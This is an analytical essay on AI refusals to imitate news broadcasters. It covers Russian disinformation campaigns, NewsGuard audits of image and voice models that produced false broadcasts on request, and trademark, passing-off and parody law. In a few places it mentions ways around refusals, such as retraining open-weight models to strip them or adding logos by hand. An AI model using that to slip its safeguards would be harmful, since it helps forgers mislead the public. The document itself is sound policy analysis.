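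NewsGuard counted 44 fakes between January and June 2025 and 421 in the same months of 2026. It first presented this as a rise of 850%, but later dropped that figure because it had searched less thoroughly in 2025. The total is a minimum, since it excludes any fakes that researchers missed. It is also not limited to AI forgeries, since a fake report can be ordinary text under a copied logo.

NewsGuard counts the fakes and is also one of the victims, with 25 in its own name. In *Russia's Latest Target*, Maitland and Sadeghi describe how Matryoshka used the company's name, logo and branding to spread stories about bribes and staff cuts.

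Campaigns differ in how they find an audience. Novaknown reports that Matryoshka posts about a dozen low-quality videos a day. Storm-1516, another Russian campaign, makes fewer, more elaborate fakes and spreads them through networks of accounts on X, often reaching tens of millions of views. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how researchers saw a Storm-1516 video with a baseless accusation against a Senate candidate spread in October. An account with few followers posted the video, and 15 automated accounts immediately shared it. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted it too. It had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

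The number of views therefore depended heavily on which accounts shared the video, and no video generator could have supplied those accounts. The same applies to the bank report. A crude forgery in a neighbourhood group chat could start a queue outside a branch, even though a perfect one posted by an unknown account may reach nobody. View counts are also a poor measure of belief, because they include people who scrolled past or recognised the fake, and possibly some automated traffic.

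Platforms tend to remove fakes after the first wave of sharing. Euronews (2026) looked at another set of Matryoshka deepfakes, which at least 10 accounts had shared within two hours with nearly identical captions. X took the clips down, but one was still on TikTok when Euronews checked. A model's refusal has the advantage of coming before anyone has seen the fake.

### What models produce when asked

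The incidents show what forgers made, but rarely which model they used or whether another model had refused their request. Audits test models directly by giving them requests and recording what they do.

For NewsGuard's audit of Google's Nano Banana Pro, Chomnalez and Rubinson drew five false claims from each of six categories, including health, US politics and global brands. The model met all 30 requests. Nine of the prompts involved public figures, and the model depicted them every time. In three cases it added convincing, unrequested details. For a false story about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, for example, it made a screenshot of a social media post with the chief executive's name in the handle, although the prompt had not named her.

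The images carried a visible watermark in one corner, which users could easily crop out. They also contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that suitable software can detect. The invisible watermark helps a fact-checker who has the software, but not a bank customer looking at a screenshot on a phone.

If the prompts were a random sample of such requests, a score of 30 out of 30 would be compatible with a refusal rate of up to roughly one in ten. For a model that refuses a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no refusals in 30 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.095. But the prompts were not a random sample, because NewsGuard chose claims that would work well as images.

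The audit also doesn't isolate the effect of identity signals. Every prompt contained a false claim, but only some asked for a report by a named broadcaster. A model that refused those prompts might have done so because of the falsehood rather than the broadcaster's name. A better test would request the same claim in versions 1, 3 and 4 of the bank report and compare the refusal rates. If a model refused version 1 85% of the time and version 4 90% of the time, the broadcaster's marks would have raised the refusal rate by only 5 percentage points. The test should also include legitimate requests, such as props for a film, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on NewsGuard's test.

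NewsGuard ran the audit within two weeks of the model's release in November 2025, so the results describe one product at launch. NewsGuard also sells safety services to AI developers and has a commercial interest in showing that they need them, so independent repeats of the audit would be useful. Still, the images themselves are good evidence that the model made fake broadcasts on request.

Other products were more restrictive, at least about people. NewsGuard found in August 2024 that the image generator Midjourney blocked all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. OpenAI said it designed its video generator Sora to block depictions of living public figures without their consent. But neither the later Sora 2 nor Nano Banana Pro had any stated safeguard against depicting companies and brands. Under those policies, Sora might have refused to generate the correspondent's face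 in version 5, but no stated rule barred the broadcaster's logo in version 4.

Speech and text tools can also be used to make forgeries. NewsGuard tested three voice assistants and found that ChatGPT and Gemini readily produced audio of false claims, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined. Ramsey mentions an earlier Which? investigation that found chatbots could write convincing scam messages. These results concern false or fraudulent content in general, and an assistant that reads out a false claim in its own voice has not impersonated a broadcaster. But they show that companies handle similar requests differently, so a user refused by one service may succeed with another.

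Models are also poor at detecting fakes made by other models. NewsGuard gave videos made with Sora to three leading chatbots, which failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of tests, depending on the chatbot. One of the three was ChatGPT, which is made by the same company as Sora. A customer who asked a chatbot whether the bank broadcast was real could not have relied on the answer.

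### What a forger can use instead

The effect of a refusal depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of forgeries for which the forger would turn to a model that follows the rule, *r* the chance that the model refuses every attempt, and *s* the chance that a forger who meets a refusal finishes the job another way. Then

share of forgeries prevented = *a* × *r* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of forgers would use such a model and that it refuses them 90% of the time. If the missing part is a logo, nearly all of those refused can add it by hand, so *s*, the share who get the missing part another way, might be 0.95, and refusal prevents under 4% of the forgeries. If the missing part is a cloned voice and half of them can get one elsewhere, refusal prevents 36%. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so an audit that reported only refusals would not show the difference.

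Refusal also prevents fewer forgeries if people keep trying. If a model refuses each attempt with a probability of 90%, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has only about a 35% chance of being refused every time. The share of voice forgeries prevented would then fall from 36% to 14%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that reliably recognises the request will keep refusing it, but a high refusal rate on single prompts can still overstate the protection.

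Organised campaigns have many ways to fake trusted sources without AI models. EU DisinfoLab (2022) documented the Russian operation Doppelganger, which cloned the websites of real outlets at imitation web addresses and promoted the copies through fake Facebook accounts. EU DisinfoLab's report came out two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A determined group could therefore have made version 4 of the bank report, as a web page, before chatbots were widely available.

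Campaigns can also run models themselves. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that the network CopyCop (also called Storm-1516) had created at least 200 new fictional media websites since March 2025, as well as sites impersonating real media brands. The network was using open-source language models. These models are open-weight, meaning that people can download their parameters and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't supervise their use. People can also retrain them to remove their refusals. Recorded Future's evidence is about language models, so it doesn't establish that the network could get equally good voices or video this way.

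These groups have staff as well as software. *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation that runs influence campaigns. They include an internal report on the agency's effort to discredit Ukraine's president with a video passed off as a story from the broadcaster Al Arabiya. The report was created within days of the hoax appearing. An organisation that writes internal reports on its hoaxes can probably also find someone to edit a video. According to NPR, Storm-1516 often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces, which takes more organisation than prompting a model.

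The case for refusal is stronger for people who lack those resources. A teenager with a grudge against a bank, or a lone fraudster, may have no editing skills and no wish to install a model, and might forge a broadcast only if a service could produce a finished one in seconds. There is little direct evidence on how many such people there are. Investigators look for networks, so they seldom see one-off fakes in private chats, and they can't observe forgeries that people abandoned after a refusal. Published cases are therefore biased towards forgers who had a way around any refusal they met.

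Refusal can also reduce the number of fakes, even if it doesn't make any single fake impossible. If a model's refusal added an hour of work to each video, a campaign producing a dozen a day would need twelve more hours of labour daily. A government could easily pay for that, but a content farm that earns a few pounds from a typical video might have to stop making most of them. The operators of the network DFRLab described put so little effort into their videos that at least one channel left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its published descriptions. People working that carelessly may well stop when the easy method stops working. But their channels copied no real outlet, so a rule about identity signals would not have affected them.

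Speed matters most for false claims tied to a particular event. If a bank's app fails one afternoon, a forged report of frozen withdrawals will seem plausible for only a few hours. Delaying the forgery until the next morning could be as good as preventing it. The same delay would hardly affect a smear against a politician, which can run at any time in a campaign.

Refusals may also push forgers towards models that are harder to monitor. An image from Nano Banana Pro carries an invisible watermark, and a company that hosts a model can keep records and close accounts. Someone who switches to an open-weight model may leave no watermark or company records. A refusal could therefore make organised groups' forgeries slightly harder to produce but also harder to detect. This matters less for unskilled users, because many of them would not switch.

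### What refusal would prevent in each version of the bank report

The estimates below assume that several leading services refuse consistently and that open-weight models remain available. They are judgments based on the cases and substitutes above, because no study has measured how many forgeries refusals prevent.

| Version | Easiest substitute for the model | Share of forgeries a refusal would plausibly prevent |
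|---|---|---|
| 1. Generic news style | Writing the text, or using an open-weight language model | Very small |
| 2. One broadcaster's manner, without its name | Editing a generic report to resemble the broadcaster's | Very small for text, somewhat larger for video |
| 3. The broadcaster's name added | Typing the name | Close to zero |
| 4. Name, logo, layout and byline | Editing a real page or broadcast | Small overall, but larger among casual forgers |
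| 5. The correspondent's cloned face and voice | Another cloning tool | Moderate among unskilled forgers, small among organised groups |

A model could refuse version 1 only on the grounds that its claim is false, because the report contains no identity signal. Even if the model refused, a person could easily write a few paragraphs saying that a bank has halted withdrawals. A refusal would have more effect on someone who wanted hundreds of variations for hundreds of accounts, though open-weight language models can already write those.

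Version 2 takes more skill to write by hand, because the forger has to know how the broadcaster sounds. But the broadcaster's work is public, and most readers wouldn't notice small mistakes. In a video, the broadcaster's pacing, camera angles and graphics are harder to reproduce, so a model's refusal would hinder forgers more. The doctored Euronews clips suggest that many forgers would reuse genuine footage instead.

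A refusal would prevent almost nothing in version 3, because the user can type the name. The TikTok accounts show that people who want to impersonate an outlet already add its marks themselves.

Version 4 depends more on the format. A text version needs only a name and a byline. A realistic picture of a broadcast needs a layout in which the logo, captions and presenter fit together, which Nano Banana Pro supplied within seconds. Without such a model, people with basic editing skills could still alter a real screenshot. Some casual forgers would give up or produce something less convincing, while groups such as Matryoshka would continue much as before.

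Refusal has its greatest effect on version 5, because a person can't type or paste in a moving face and a matching voice. The voice is probably more important, as several of the fakes above paired existing footage or graphics with new speech. A model that refused to animate the correspondent's face but still cloned the voice would give a forger most of what these campaigns have used. If only one company refused both, many users would try a competitor. If all the major hosted services refused both, an unskilled forger would have to find and learn a less convenient tool, and the rumour about the bank might fade in the meantime.

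## How does trademark law decide that a copy confuses people?

A developer that wants its model to refuse misleading imitations needs to tell which ones would mislead. Courts face a similar problem in trademark cases. A trademark is a word, phrase or symbol that shows where a product comes from, so a broadcaster's name and logo usually qualify. When one company sues another for using its name, American judges decide the case by the likelihood of confusion, that is, whether an appreciable number of ordinary consumers would mistake who made or approved something.

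The confusion has to be about origin. In the bank example, a court would ask whether viewers thought the broadcaster had made or approved the report, not whether they believed the bank had halted withdrawals. The broadcaster would have no claim over Version 1 of the report, which is false but carries nobody's mark. It might well have a claim if a stranger published a report under its name, even if that report were true.

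Judges used to define confusion about a product's origin more narrowly. Lemley and McKenna (2009), in *Irrelevant Confusion*, describe a 1912 case in which a company that sold Borden milk failed to stop another company from selling Borden ice cream. The milk company sold no ice cream, so it could not show it had lost any customers, even if people thought the two companies were the same. By 1924 another court was willing to stop a manufacturer from trading as "The Vogue Hat Company". Some shoppers might have thought Vogue magazine made the hats, and others that it had sponsored or approved them. Courts now count both mistakes as confusion. A forger who described the bank report as made "in partnership with" the broadcaster could therefore infringe, even though viewers would know someone else had produced it.

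### The eight Polaroid factors

Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for judging confusion. Courts in New York use one from a dispute between Polaroid, the camera company, and Polarad, which sold microwave and television equipment. In *Polaroid Corporation v. Polarad Electronics Corporation*, Judge Friendly (1961) listed eight factors that affect a trademark owner's chance of success when the two companies' products differ.

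The factors are easiest to follow with names that are similar but not identical. Suppose the broadcaster in the bank example is Kestrel News, and the forger labels the false report "Kestrel Newsdesk".

The strength of a mark is how firmly the public connects it with one source. "Polaroid" was strong because the company had coined the word. "Kestrel" is strong for a news service because kestrels have nothing to do with news, and years of broadcasting would make it stronger. "News 24" would be weaker because it mostly describes the service. In practice, it is hard to predict how a court will treat this factor. Beebe, in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006), found that trial courts' treatment of it had diverged remarkably from the doctrine that appeal courts set out.

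Courts judge similarity by how people come across the two names, not by comparing them side by side. "Kestrel Newsdesk" keeps the distinctive word and sounds like one of the broadcaster's own programmes. A viewer who saw it for two seconds in the corner of a phone screen might not notice any difference.

Proximity is how close the products are. Polaroid worked mainly in optics and Polarad in electronics, and they came closest in television, which involves both. The forger and the broadcaster both offer news reports to the public, so their products are extremely close.

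When the products differ, courts ask whether the trademark owner is likely to "bridge the gap" by entering the other company's market. Kestrel News already covers banks, so there is no gap to bridge. The factor would matter if the forger used the name for a savings app, because customers might think the broadcaster had expanded into finance.

Actual confusion means evidence that people have made the mistake. Polaroid relied mostly on messages meant for Polarad that reached Polaroid instead, and Friendly found them unimpressive. In the bank case, the evidence might be that customers rang Kestrel News about the report or told bank staff they had seen it there. Courts don't require such evidence, which helps broadcasters because they could collect it only after the queue at the bank had formed.

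The sixth factor is the defendant's good faith in choosing the name. Polarad's founder said he had combined letters from his own name and a friend's with "rad" for radio, although he admitted having known something of Polaroid at the time. The forger has no such innocent explanation. In theory good faith is only one of eight factors, but Lemley and McKenna cite Beebe's work as showing that judges tend to fall back on their view of the defendant's intent.

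The quality of a defendant's product can help or hurt its case. Polarad argued that its high standards had spared Polaroid's reputation from harm, but a well-made product is also easier to mistake for the original. A polished forgery of a news broadcast would fool more viewers than a clumsy one, and its false story would damage the broadcaster's reputation among viewers who never learned that it was forged.

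Finally, courts consider how sophisticated the buyers are. Polarad sold complex equipment to industrial customers and the government, who could be expected to know which company they were dealing with. The bank's customers include a few professional investors, but most are ordinary people who might see the report on a phone and feel they have to act at once.

Nearly every factor favours Kestrel News, but judges do not simply count the factors. Friendly called even this long list incomplete, and later judges in the same court have stressed that they do not apply it mechanically. Lim (2022) considers three factors much more useful than the rest: actual confusion, the similarity of the marks and the proximity of the products. Lim argues that intent, the strength of the mark and the sophistication of buyers either fail to reflect real purchasing conditions or fit better within broader factors.

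Polaroid lost at trial because the judge found that it had not adequately shown confusion and had waited too long to sue. Friendly upheld the result because of the delay, without deciding the question of confusion. Polaroid had known about Polarad since 1945 but did not sue until 1956, by which time Polarad's annual sales had grown from $12,000 to about $6 million. A report forged in a broadcaster's name, by contrast, might do its damage before the broadcaster's lawyers could file anything.

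### When the name is identical

Version 3 of the bank report carries the broadcaster's exact name, so most of this analysis is unnecessary. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, which let publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere proceed, McMahon (2025) held that a court need not work through the Polaroid factors when the marks are identical. The factors help judges compare marks that are similar but distinct, and a stranger who puts "Kestrel News" on a news report is using the same mark as the broadcaster.

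This shortcut works for a forgery because both the name and the product are the same. An identical name alone does not always confuse people. Lemley and McKenna point out that Dell the bookseller existed before Dell the computer company, and that an airline and a removals firm both use the name United. An article criticising Kestrel News would contain its exact name too. A model that treated every exact match as a sign of impersonation would refuse to help with much ordinary writing, including most writing about the news media.

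### How many people have to be confused

Courts require only an appreciable number of consumers to be confused, not a majority. They officially have no fixed threshold, but in a talk summarised by Written Description (2019), a blog about intellectual property research, the trademark lawyer David Bernstein argued that the threshold is about 15% in practice.

One of the main precedents concerned a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. In a survey, 15% of people thought that the distiller of Beefeater gin sponsored it. The trial court dismissed this as a small percentage, but in 1976 the appeals court disagreed, partly because the potential customers were the entire restaurant-going public. In 1980 another appeals court found a high possibility of confusion in a survey where about 15% of people associated a "Texon" sign with Exxon. Lower figures have sometimes been enough. Lemley and McKenna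 mention a case over joke T-shirts that an insurance company won when about 10% of people thought it had gone along with the product. But courts in the circuit that decided the Beefeater case treat survey results below 10% as strong evidence against infringement.

These percentages come from disputes over gin, petrol and clothing, where one confused customer usually means one mistaken purchase. A forged news report could contribute to a bank run even if it fooled only a small share of customers. At a bank with two million customers, if 1% believed that the report came from a trusted broadcaster, 20,000 people might try to withdraw their money. A trademark court might consider 1% negligible, so a developer that used the 15% threshold for its model would allow forgeries that could do serious harm.

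A low threshold also harms people who were not confused. At the event where Bernstein spoke, Beebe raised the interests of the other 85%. Some of them may have found Sign of the Beefeater a helpful and clever name for a restaurant, and they would lose it because a minority had misunderstood it. The equivalent for a model would be refusing a film studio's request for a realistic news broadcast because some viewers might mistake a clip for real news.

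### How a confusion survey works

Isaacson and Botner explain in the *Trademark Reporter* that respondents in an Eveready survey see only the allegedly infringing mark. The questions test whether they connect it with the older mark. For the bank report, researchers would show people the forged clip without mentioning Kestrel News, then ask who they thought had made it, whether anyone else had approved it, and why they thought so.

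Some survey respondents will name a famous broadcaster whatever they see, because it is the first one that comes to mind. To allow for this, researchers randomly assign other respondents to a control group, which sees a version without the disputed feature. The control should otherwise be as similar as possible to the original, according to *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter in a manual for American judges. In a dispute over the trademark South Beach Diet, for example, the test product was a food bar with "South Beach" on the wrapper, and the control was the same bar with "Solutions" instead.

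Suppose that 38% of the test group say that Kestrel News made or approved the forged report. The control group watches the same clip under an invented name, and 12% of them still say Kestrel News. Then

net confusion = 38% − 12% = 26%.

The 26% is the share of respondents whom the broadcaster's name itself confused. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.1 percentage points,

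so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 34%. Even the bottom of that range is above 15%. The example resembles a real case from 2009, cited by Diamond and colleagues, in which 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group were confused, for a net figure of 25.4%.

The older 15% rulings are harder to interpret because, as Bernstein noted, many of them, including the Beefeater case, date from before researchers consistently used control groups. Their figures therefore measure gross confusion, which includes guesses and other noise. If 8% of people would have linked any restaurant with a gin brand, the net figure in the Beefeater case would have been only 7%. Written Description asks whether a well-controlled result of 7% today should be at least as persuasive as 15% was then, and courts have not settled the question.

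The choice of control can also change the result a lot. In the example, the control clip changed only the broadcaster's name and kept its graphics and pacing. Some of the 12% may have recognised these instead of guessing. A second control group, which saw a generic news clip, would show how many. If only 5% of that group named Kestrel News, then the graphics and pacing account for 7 percentage points of the confusion and the name for another 26, which makes net confusion 33% when measured against the generic clip. Diamond and colleagues recommend additional control groups for this purpose, for example to find out whether a package's lettering or its colouring causes the confusion.

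Beebe found that, despite these advantages, companies rarely presented surveys and courts rarely credited them. Surveys also leave out much of what makes a forgery effective. A respondent paid to watch the bank report has no money at risk, no deadline and no worried relatives forwarding it. Lim likewise includes surveys among the evidence that fails to capture real purchasing conditions.

### Using a name to talk about its owner

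The bank report uses two trademarks, the bank's name to indicate its subject and the broadcaster's name to indicate its source. American courts treat these uses differently under a doctrine called nominative fair use, which lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner's product as long as they don't imply endorsement.

The doctrine comes from a lawsuit by the pop group New Kids on the Block against two newspapers, USA Today and The Star. Both had invited readers to vote for their favourite member of the group by calling a paid telephone line, at 50 cents a call for USA Today and 95 cents a minute for The Star. The group also ran paid telephone lines for fans, and argued that the polls implied its sponsorship. Kozinski (1992), in *The New Kids on the Block v. Gannett Satellite Information Network, Inc*, a ruling that lawyers usually cite as New Kids on the Block v. News America Publishing,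 rejected the claim and set three conditions for using someone else's mark:

1. People could not readily identify the product or service without the mark.
2. The user takes only as much of the mark as is reasonably necessary to identify it.
3. The user does nothing else to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses the use.

The newspapers met all three requirements. Nobody could sensibly discuss the group without its name, and the newspapers had printed the name but not the distinctive logo. USA Today had asked whether the group was "a turn off", which didn't suggest a partnership. It didn't matter that the newspapers made money from the polls or competed with the group for its fans' spending. Kozinski reasoned that criticism, comparison and news reporting would become almost impossible if every mention of a company's name could lead to a lawsuit.

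In the forged report, the reference to the bank would probably meet these conditions. The report has to name the bank to say anything about it, and nothing in it suggests that the bank made it. The bank may have other legal claims over the falsehood, but it doesn't have a strong claim for trademark confusion. The use of the broadcaster's name fails the third condition, because the forger included it only to make viewers think that the broadcaster stands behind the report.

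For a model, this distinction is more useful than a list of forbidden names. A model that applied it could still summarise what Kestrel News reported yesterday, or write a complaint about its coverage. The second condition is also a reason to be more cautious with logos than with names, since a writer can usually refer to a broadcaster without its logo. A lesson on spotting forged logos is an exception, because the logo is its subject.

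### When a style belongs to someone

Kozinski says the main drawback of trademark rights is that they remove words from the language. For that reason, nobody can own the ordinary name of a type of product. Similar reasoning keeps anyone from owning the style of a genre. If one broadcaster owned the measured tone, the strip of text along the bottom of the screen and the practice of putting the main fact first, its competitors would struggle to make anything that looked like news. Writers are therefore generally free to copy a genre or manner of writing, as version 1 of the bank report and most of the text in version 2 do.

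American law can protect a distinctive overall presentation as trade dress, which can include the packaging, colours and layout that together identify a product's source. Beebe (2014) explains in the casebook *Trademark Law* that courts judge the distinctiveness of packaging differently from that of product design. In 1992 the Supreme Court protected the festive décor of a chain of Mexican restaurants, Taco Cabana, without requiring proof that the public already associated it with the chain. In 2000, in a case about children's clothes, it required such proof for product design. A channel's graphics and studio set seem closer to packaging, while its prose is closer to the product, so a claim over writing style alone would be much harder to win.

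Leaving out a source's name doesn't necessarily avoid confusion, because other parts of a presentation can identify the source. Lemley and McKenna describe a case in which a company sold T-shirts in the colours of several universities, including Louisiana State, with slogans that alluded to their football teams. Louisiana State's name and logo weren't on the shirts, but the court still ordered the company to stop because the designs created a link with the universities in buyers' minds. A video in version 2 of the bank report could create the same kind of link if it combined a channel's colours, typeface and opening music.

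Adding a different name can help prevent confusion. The makers of Excedrin PM, a nighttime painkiller, sued the makers of Tylenol PM over similar packaging and the shared letters "PM". The court found no confusion because the names Excedrin and Tylenol were prominent and clearly different. This supports partial compliance by AI models, such as putting an invented channel's name on a realistic news layout. But shoppers already knew Tylenol as a separate brand, whereas viewers might take an unfamiliar channel for an offshoot of the one it resembles. Someone could also crop the invented name out of a video before sharing it, while a box of pills reaches the customer with its label intact.

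### Passing off in the UK and the average consumer in the EU

In the UK, a business can sue for passing off, which means presenting one's own goods or words as someone else's, even without a registered trademark. It must prove that its name or presentation has goodwill, that the defendant made a misrepresentation likely to deceive the public, and that this has caused or will probably cause damage. In 1990 the House of Lords used this test to stop a company from selling lemon juice in a plastic lemon like Jif's. The rival's label had a different name, but shoppers relied on the lemon's shape. The case balances the Tylenol case by showing that a different name prevents confusion only if people read it.

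EU courts judge confusion from the viewpoint of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This consumer can rarely compare two marks side by side and relies on an imperfect memory of them. As in the US, an exact copy makes the case simpler. In the EU, the owner of a registered mark need not prove likely confusion when someone uses an identical sign for identical goods or services.

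The average consumer is a legal standard, not a percentage from a survey. Written Description reports that the legal scholar Graeme Dinwoodie has observed UK courts growing more sceptical of surveys, and that he warned that judges who reject them may simply substitute their own impressions. At the same event, Beebe described an American judge in a case about "Miss Seventeen" girdles who apparently walked around the courthouse asking teenage girls whether they would connect the girdles with Seventeen magazine. A model has a similar problem when it guesses how an audience will react without data about that audience.

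### Does most confusion matter?

Lemley and McKenna think that courts have blocked far too many uses of trademarks that cause only harmless confusion. They open with the 2006 World Cup, where a beer company had given Dutch fans trousers in their team's colours. FIFA, which runs the tournament, objected that people might think the team had sponsored the trousers, so more than a thousand fans watched the match in their underwear. A mistake about who sponsored free trousers would probably not have hurt anyone.

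One proposal would limit trademark infringement to confusion about who made a product or who is responsible for its quality. Someone who buys a McDonald's hamburger may know that a local franchisee cooked it, but still expects McDonald's to be responsible for its quality. Confusion about any other relationship would count only if the trademark owner showed that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people bought. Courts already require proof of materiality in false advertising cases.

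Part of the evidence comes from a marketing study in which people learned that a clothing company's supplier or celebrity endorser had behaved badly or incompetently. Their opinion of the company did not change unless they also learned that it had known about the behaviour and condoned it. So people are also unlikely to blame a company much for the behaviour of a business they mistake for its partner.

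This argument doesn't change the case against the bank forgery. Viewers would think the broadcaster had checked the story, which is confusion about responsibility for quality, and some would move their money because of it. The critique matters more for harmless appearances of a mark. Lemley and McKenna mention the television series *Heroes*, in which a character put her hand into a waste disposal unit whose brand name was visible for a couple of seconds. The manufacturer sued, and the network obscured the name in later releases. A model that removed every logo from fictional scenes would make the same concession without being asked.

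Lemley and McKenna's most interesting objection is that trademark law can create the confusion it is supposed to prevent. Shoppers understand that a shop can put its own cola beside Coca-Cola without Coca-Cola's approval, because shops have long arranged their shelves that way. If courts had required permission, shoppers would have assumed that the two companies had a deal. Lemley and McKenna suggest that something like this has already happened with university T-shirts, which people now expect to be licensed. Similarly, if all the major AI models always refused to draw real logos, audiences might start to treat a logo as proof of authenticity, which would help forgers who use other tools. Nobody has tested this, and it seems unlikely while logos remain so easy to copy by hand.

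McGeveran and McKenna (2013) argue that the growth of reasoning about confusion has overwhelmed older limits on trademark rights that protected competition and communication. Developers could repeat that history if they considered only whether an output might confuse someone and ignored what the user would lose by a refusal. The clearest example is the loss of parody.

### What trademark law leaves out

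Trademark law mainly governs commerce. The 2018 edition of Beebe's casebook lists two requirements that must be met before confusion is considered: the defendant must have used the mark in commerce, and in connection with the sale of goods or services. McMahon framed the question as whether consumers saw the mark in connection with a commercial transaction. A fake BBC report that promotes an investment scheme clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a forged bank report qualifies if a teenager posts it in a group chat out of spite, or if a foreign government spreads it to cause panic. Even a forger who has bet against the bank's shares profits from the panic, not from selling the report. Some of the most harmful impersonation may therefore fall outside trademark law, so a developer would be unwise to treat the law as a complete list of what its model should refuse.

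Trademark courts also judge a use that has already reached the market. They can look at the product, its packaging, where it is sold and who buys it. The judges in the Polaroid case had eleven years of sales figures, letters and advertisements. A model has a request and perhaps some earlier conversation, and it has to decide before anyone has seen the result. The table compares the information in a request with what a court would want to know.

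| Part of the test | What a model can tell at the moment of the request |
|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | A good deal for famous outlets, less for a local station |
| Similarity | Almost everything, because it can compare its output with the real name, logo and layout |
| Proximity of the products, and bridging the gap | Whether the output is a news report, but not what the user will turn it into |
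| Actual confusion | Nothing, because nobody has seen the output |
| Good faith | Only the purpose that the user gives, which may be untrue |
| Quality | How realistic the output is |
| Sophistication of the audience | Only what the user says about who will see it |
| The owner's consent | Nothing reliable, even if the user works for the broadcaster |
| Nominative fair use | Whether the name refers to the source or labels the output as its work, and whether the logo is needed |

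Of the three factors that Lim considers most useful, a model can assess similarity very well and proximity fairly well, but it has no evidence of actual confusion. It is least able to judge intent, which courts often rely on. A bank's fraud trainer and a fraudster might send the same request for version 4 of the report and receive the same picture, though only the trainer's audience would know that it was a forgery. The model could not tell these cases apart by comparing logos.

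Developers could answer some of these questions before releasing a model by running confusion surveys on samples of its output. One group could see version 4 of the bank report and another the same report from an invented channel, both shown as cropped clips on a phone to make the test realistic. Comparing net confusion across kinds of output would show which signals mislead people most, and whether an invented name or a visible label reduces the effect. The model could then apply a rule based on those results instead of guessing how each new audience would react.

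## When does parody or a label make an imitation acceptable?

A spoof news bulletin may carry a real broadcaster's name and logo because the satirist usually wants viewers to know which broadcaster it mocks. Unlike a forgery, it gives some sign that the broadcaster did not make it, such as a disclaimer, an altered name or a story that nobody could believe for long. Judges have tended to ask whether that sign was as noticeable as the borrowed identity. Labels also pose a difficulty, because experiments suggest that labelling some items changes how people see unlabelled ones.

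### The spoof diaries of Alan Clark

Alan Clark was a British Conservative politician whose published diaries sold 60,000 copies in hardback and 150,000 in paperback. From 27 March 1997, the London Evening Standard ran a weekly parody of them by the journalist Peter Bradshaw. *Law report* (O'Hanlon, 1998) describes the layout. A photograph of Clark appeared beside the heading, which was "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary" and later "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". In the standfirst (the short introduction between a headline and an article), the newspaper told readers something about Clark and then explained that Bradshaw, whose name was in capitals, had imagined how Clark might have recorded the week's events.

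The disclosure was therefore accurate and appeared on the page every week, but it is harder to say how prominent it looked. Marks (1998), in *Clark scores a victory but strikes a blow against the art of satire*, counted the bold-print line among plenty of clues for a careful reader, while The Irish Times' *A hoot of a Clark diary by any standard* mentioned Bradshaw's "tiny by-line".

Clark sued for passing off and for false attribution of authorship, which British copyright law forbids. He told the court that he did not want to stop parodies of his diaries, according to The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name*. He objected that the column did not make its authorship clear and that it mentioned real places, dates and movements from his life. A genuine Clark column was plausible, because he often wrote for newspapers and the Standard's editor, Max Hastings, had offered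 him £60,000 a year for a real diary after Bradshaw's first piece appeared.

The newspaper argued that the column was too "whimsical and ludicrous" to mislead ordinary people. Clark produced 22 witnesses whom it had misled, including three Conservative MPs. On 21 January 1998 Mr Justice Lightman ruled for Clark. He asked whether the column had misled, or was likely to mislead, a substantial number of readers "more than momentarily and inconsequentially". He concluded that it was likely to, and said he would have reached the same conclusion without the witnesses.

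Lightman reasoned that people skimmed the Evening Standard, so many would take in the heading and the photograph without studying the standfirst. The column gave conflicting messages about its author, and the weaker message did not neutralise the stronger one. It was no defence that more careful readers would have understood. Clark's name also mattered commercially because it helped people decide whether to read the column, and Lightman thought the newspaper had designed the heading to exploit that.

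The ruling left the newspaper free to parody Clark as long as it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough. Hastings promptly announced a column headed "Not Alan Clark's Diary", with Clark's eyes blacked out in the photograph. This in effect moved the disclosure from the standfirst into the heading. The newspaper's lawyers put its legal costs at about £250,000, with damages still to come.

Satirists worried about the precedent. Bradshaw asked whether Tony Blair would now sue the impressionist Rory Bremner, but Marks thought the satirical magazine Private Eye had little to fear, because its buyers know they will get satire. The magazine itself serves as a label, whereas an AI model's output may appear where readers have no such cue. The evidence from twenty-two witnesses proves that the format could fool people, including people who knew Clark's world, but unlike a confusion survey, it doesn't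 show what share of readers were fooled.

### A whiskey bottle and a dog toy

In the United States, the leading recent case on parody and trademarks concerns a squeaky dog toy in the shape of a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. Its maker, VIP Products, changed the name to "Bad Spaniels" and "Old No. 7 Brand Tennessee Sour Mash Whiskey" to "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". VIP wanted the courts to apply the Rogers test, which comes from a 1989 ruling on the actress Ginger Rogers's complaint about the title of the film *Ginger and Fred*. Under this test, a trademark claim against an expressive work fails at the outset unless the use of the mark

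1. has no artistic relevance to the work, or
2. explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content.

The test protects artists far more than the ordinary standard of whether consumers are likely to be confused. It would protect a film title that was relevant to the film and made no explicit false claim, even if the title confused some people about whether a star had endorsed the film.

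In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously narrowed this protection. It held that the Rogers test does not apply when someone uses a trademark to identify the source of their own goods, even if the goods are also a joke. VIP had conceded that it used the name and design of its Bad Spaniels toy as its brand, so it had to face the ordinary confusion test. The Court did not decide whether the Rogers test was right in other cases. It contrasted the toy with the pop song "Barbie Girl", which used the doll's name to comment on her, not to show who had made the record.

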